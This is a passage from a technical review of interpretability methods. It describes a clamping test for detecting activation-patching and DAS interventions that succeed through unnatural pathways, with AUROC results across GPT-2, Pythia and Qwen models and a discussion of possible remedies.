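Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the intervention. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its range for the answer that the intervention produced. If a neuron's range is 0 to 3 and its activation is 5, it becomes 3.
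3. Measure how much the margin in favour of that answer falls, and divide by a typical natural margin.

Suppose an intervention gives the intended answer a margin of 3, clamping lowers it to −1, and natural margins are typically 4. The score is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so activity outside the natural range supplied as much support as a typical natural run has in total. If an unusual activation has no effect on the later layers, clamping changes nothing and the score is zero.

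The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, in which at least one neuron can leave its natural range.

| Model and task | Nearest natural activation, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
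| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

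Clamping worked well for visible pathways in every model. Liu and Chen acknowledge that these results follow partly from their definition of a wrong-mechanism success, which is based on switching silent units off. A silent unit has a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping it is almost the same as switching it off.

The in-range pathways are a harder and more useful test because clamping corrects little when every neuron stays within its range. Liu and Chen tried moving each layer's activations towards similar natural ones before clamping them, a projection that can detect unusual combinations of activations. It helped considerably in the Pythia models, but its results were close to chance on the gender task in GPT-2 and Qwen.

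### How often unmodified models do this

Liu and Chen could not tell from planted pathways how common natural ones are, so they applied the clamping test to unmodified models and measured the share of successful interventions that scored above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen.

They then made the search harder by barring DAS from the direction it had originally found and from one or more of the main directions in which activations vary. A success under these restrictions could mean that DAS had found a hidden pathway, or only that the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions. In Pythia-6.9B, with just one main direction excluded, DAS still succeeded in 24 to 33% of cases on average, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes scored above 1, which favours the second explanation.

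In Qwen, by contrast, about 30% of successes on the verb task scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded). The share was 12 to 14% on the gender task and zero on the task of choosing the right name. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the final token that drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. The restricted search succeeded in only about 6% of verb cases, so the 30% is a share of a small number of successes.

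Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the right answer in an unmodified model. Clamping can also cause later layers to compensate, so the lost margin is an unreliable estimate of how much the decision depended on unusual activity.

The low rates elsewhere are also limited as evidence. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 flagged 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, it flagged only one in-range case out of 1,182. At that rate, the test would flag about two of the unmodified model's 2,232 successes even if all of them used similar pathways. It flagged none, which is good evidence against visible pathways but almost no evidence against in-range ones.

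The test also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it can miss routes through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second feed-forward layer. They measured natural ranges on the same kinds of short, templated prompts as they used for the interventions, and more varied text might give different ranges.

### Matched inputs, penalties and later checks

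These false positives occur even when the replacements come from closely matched inputs. Makelov and colleagues used sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and Liu and Chen used pairs that differed in a single detail. Copying a whole activation is safer than copying part of it, because the network produced the whole vector itself. The copied vector can still conflict with activations elsewhere in the run, but none of the successful full patches in Liu and Chen's unmodified models scored above 1.

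Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no earlier signal at that token can bypass the patch. This removes one source of error, but Liu and Chen made all their interventions there, including the suspicious ones in Qwen.

Training a search only on the final answer can make this problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on those pathways. DAS is trained to find whatever produces the intended answer, and a planted shortcut was often easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

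Penalising unnatural activations can change which directions a search finds. Grant and colleagues penalised the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In a simulation, directions that DAS learned with the penalty alone also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful departures, and Liu and Chen's results show that a harmful patch can already be close to natural activations.

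Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2. On the gender task with visible pathways, the success rate of DAS fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but it covers one small model and requires that DAS can reach the genuine signal. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from that signal, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still used the planted pathways.

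No single check is enough, but combining several takes little effort. A researcher can compare a direction with the whole activation that contains it, test it on new prompts and in other contexts, and look for later neurons that become active only after the patch. The researcher can then clamp those neurons to see whether the answer depends on them. If it does, the patch may still be useful for controlling the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally works.

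The result also depends on which interventions the researcher averages over. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating this choice and reporting a confidence interval with the score. For example, swapping each internal variable with a probability of 0.5 tests an explanation under much more severe changes than a probability of 0.1 does. Estimating an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 interventions under the paper's simplest formula. The interval covers only sampling uncertainty, so a patch that always worked through a hidden pathway would still get a high score and a narrow interval.
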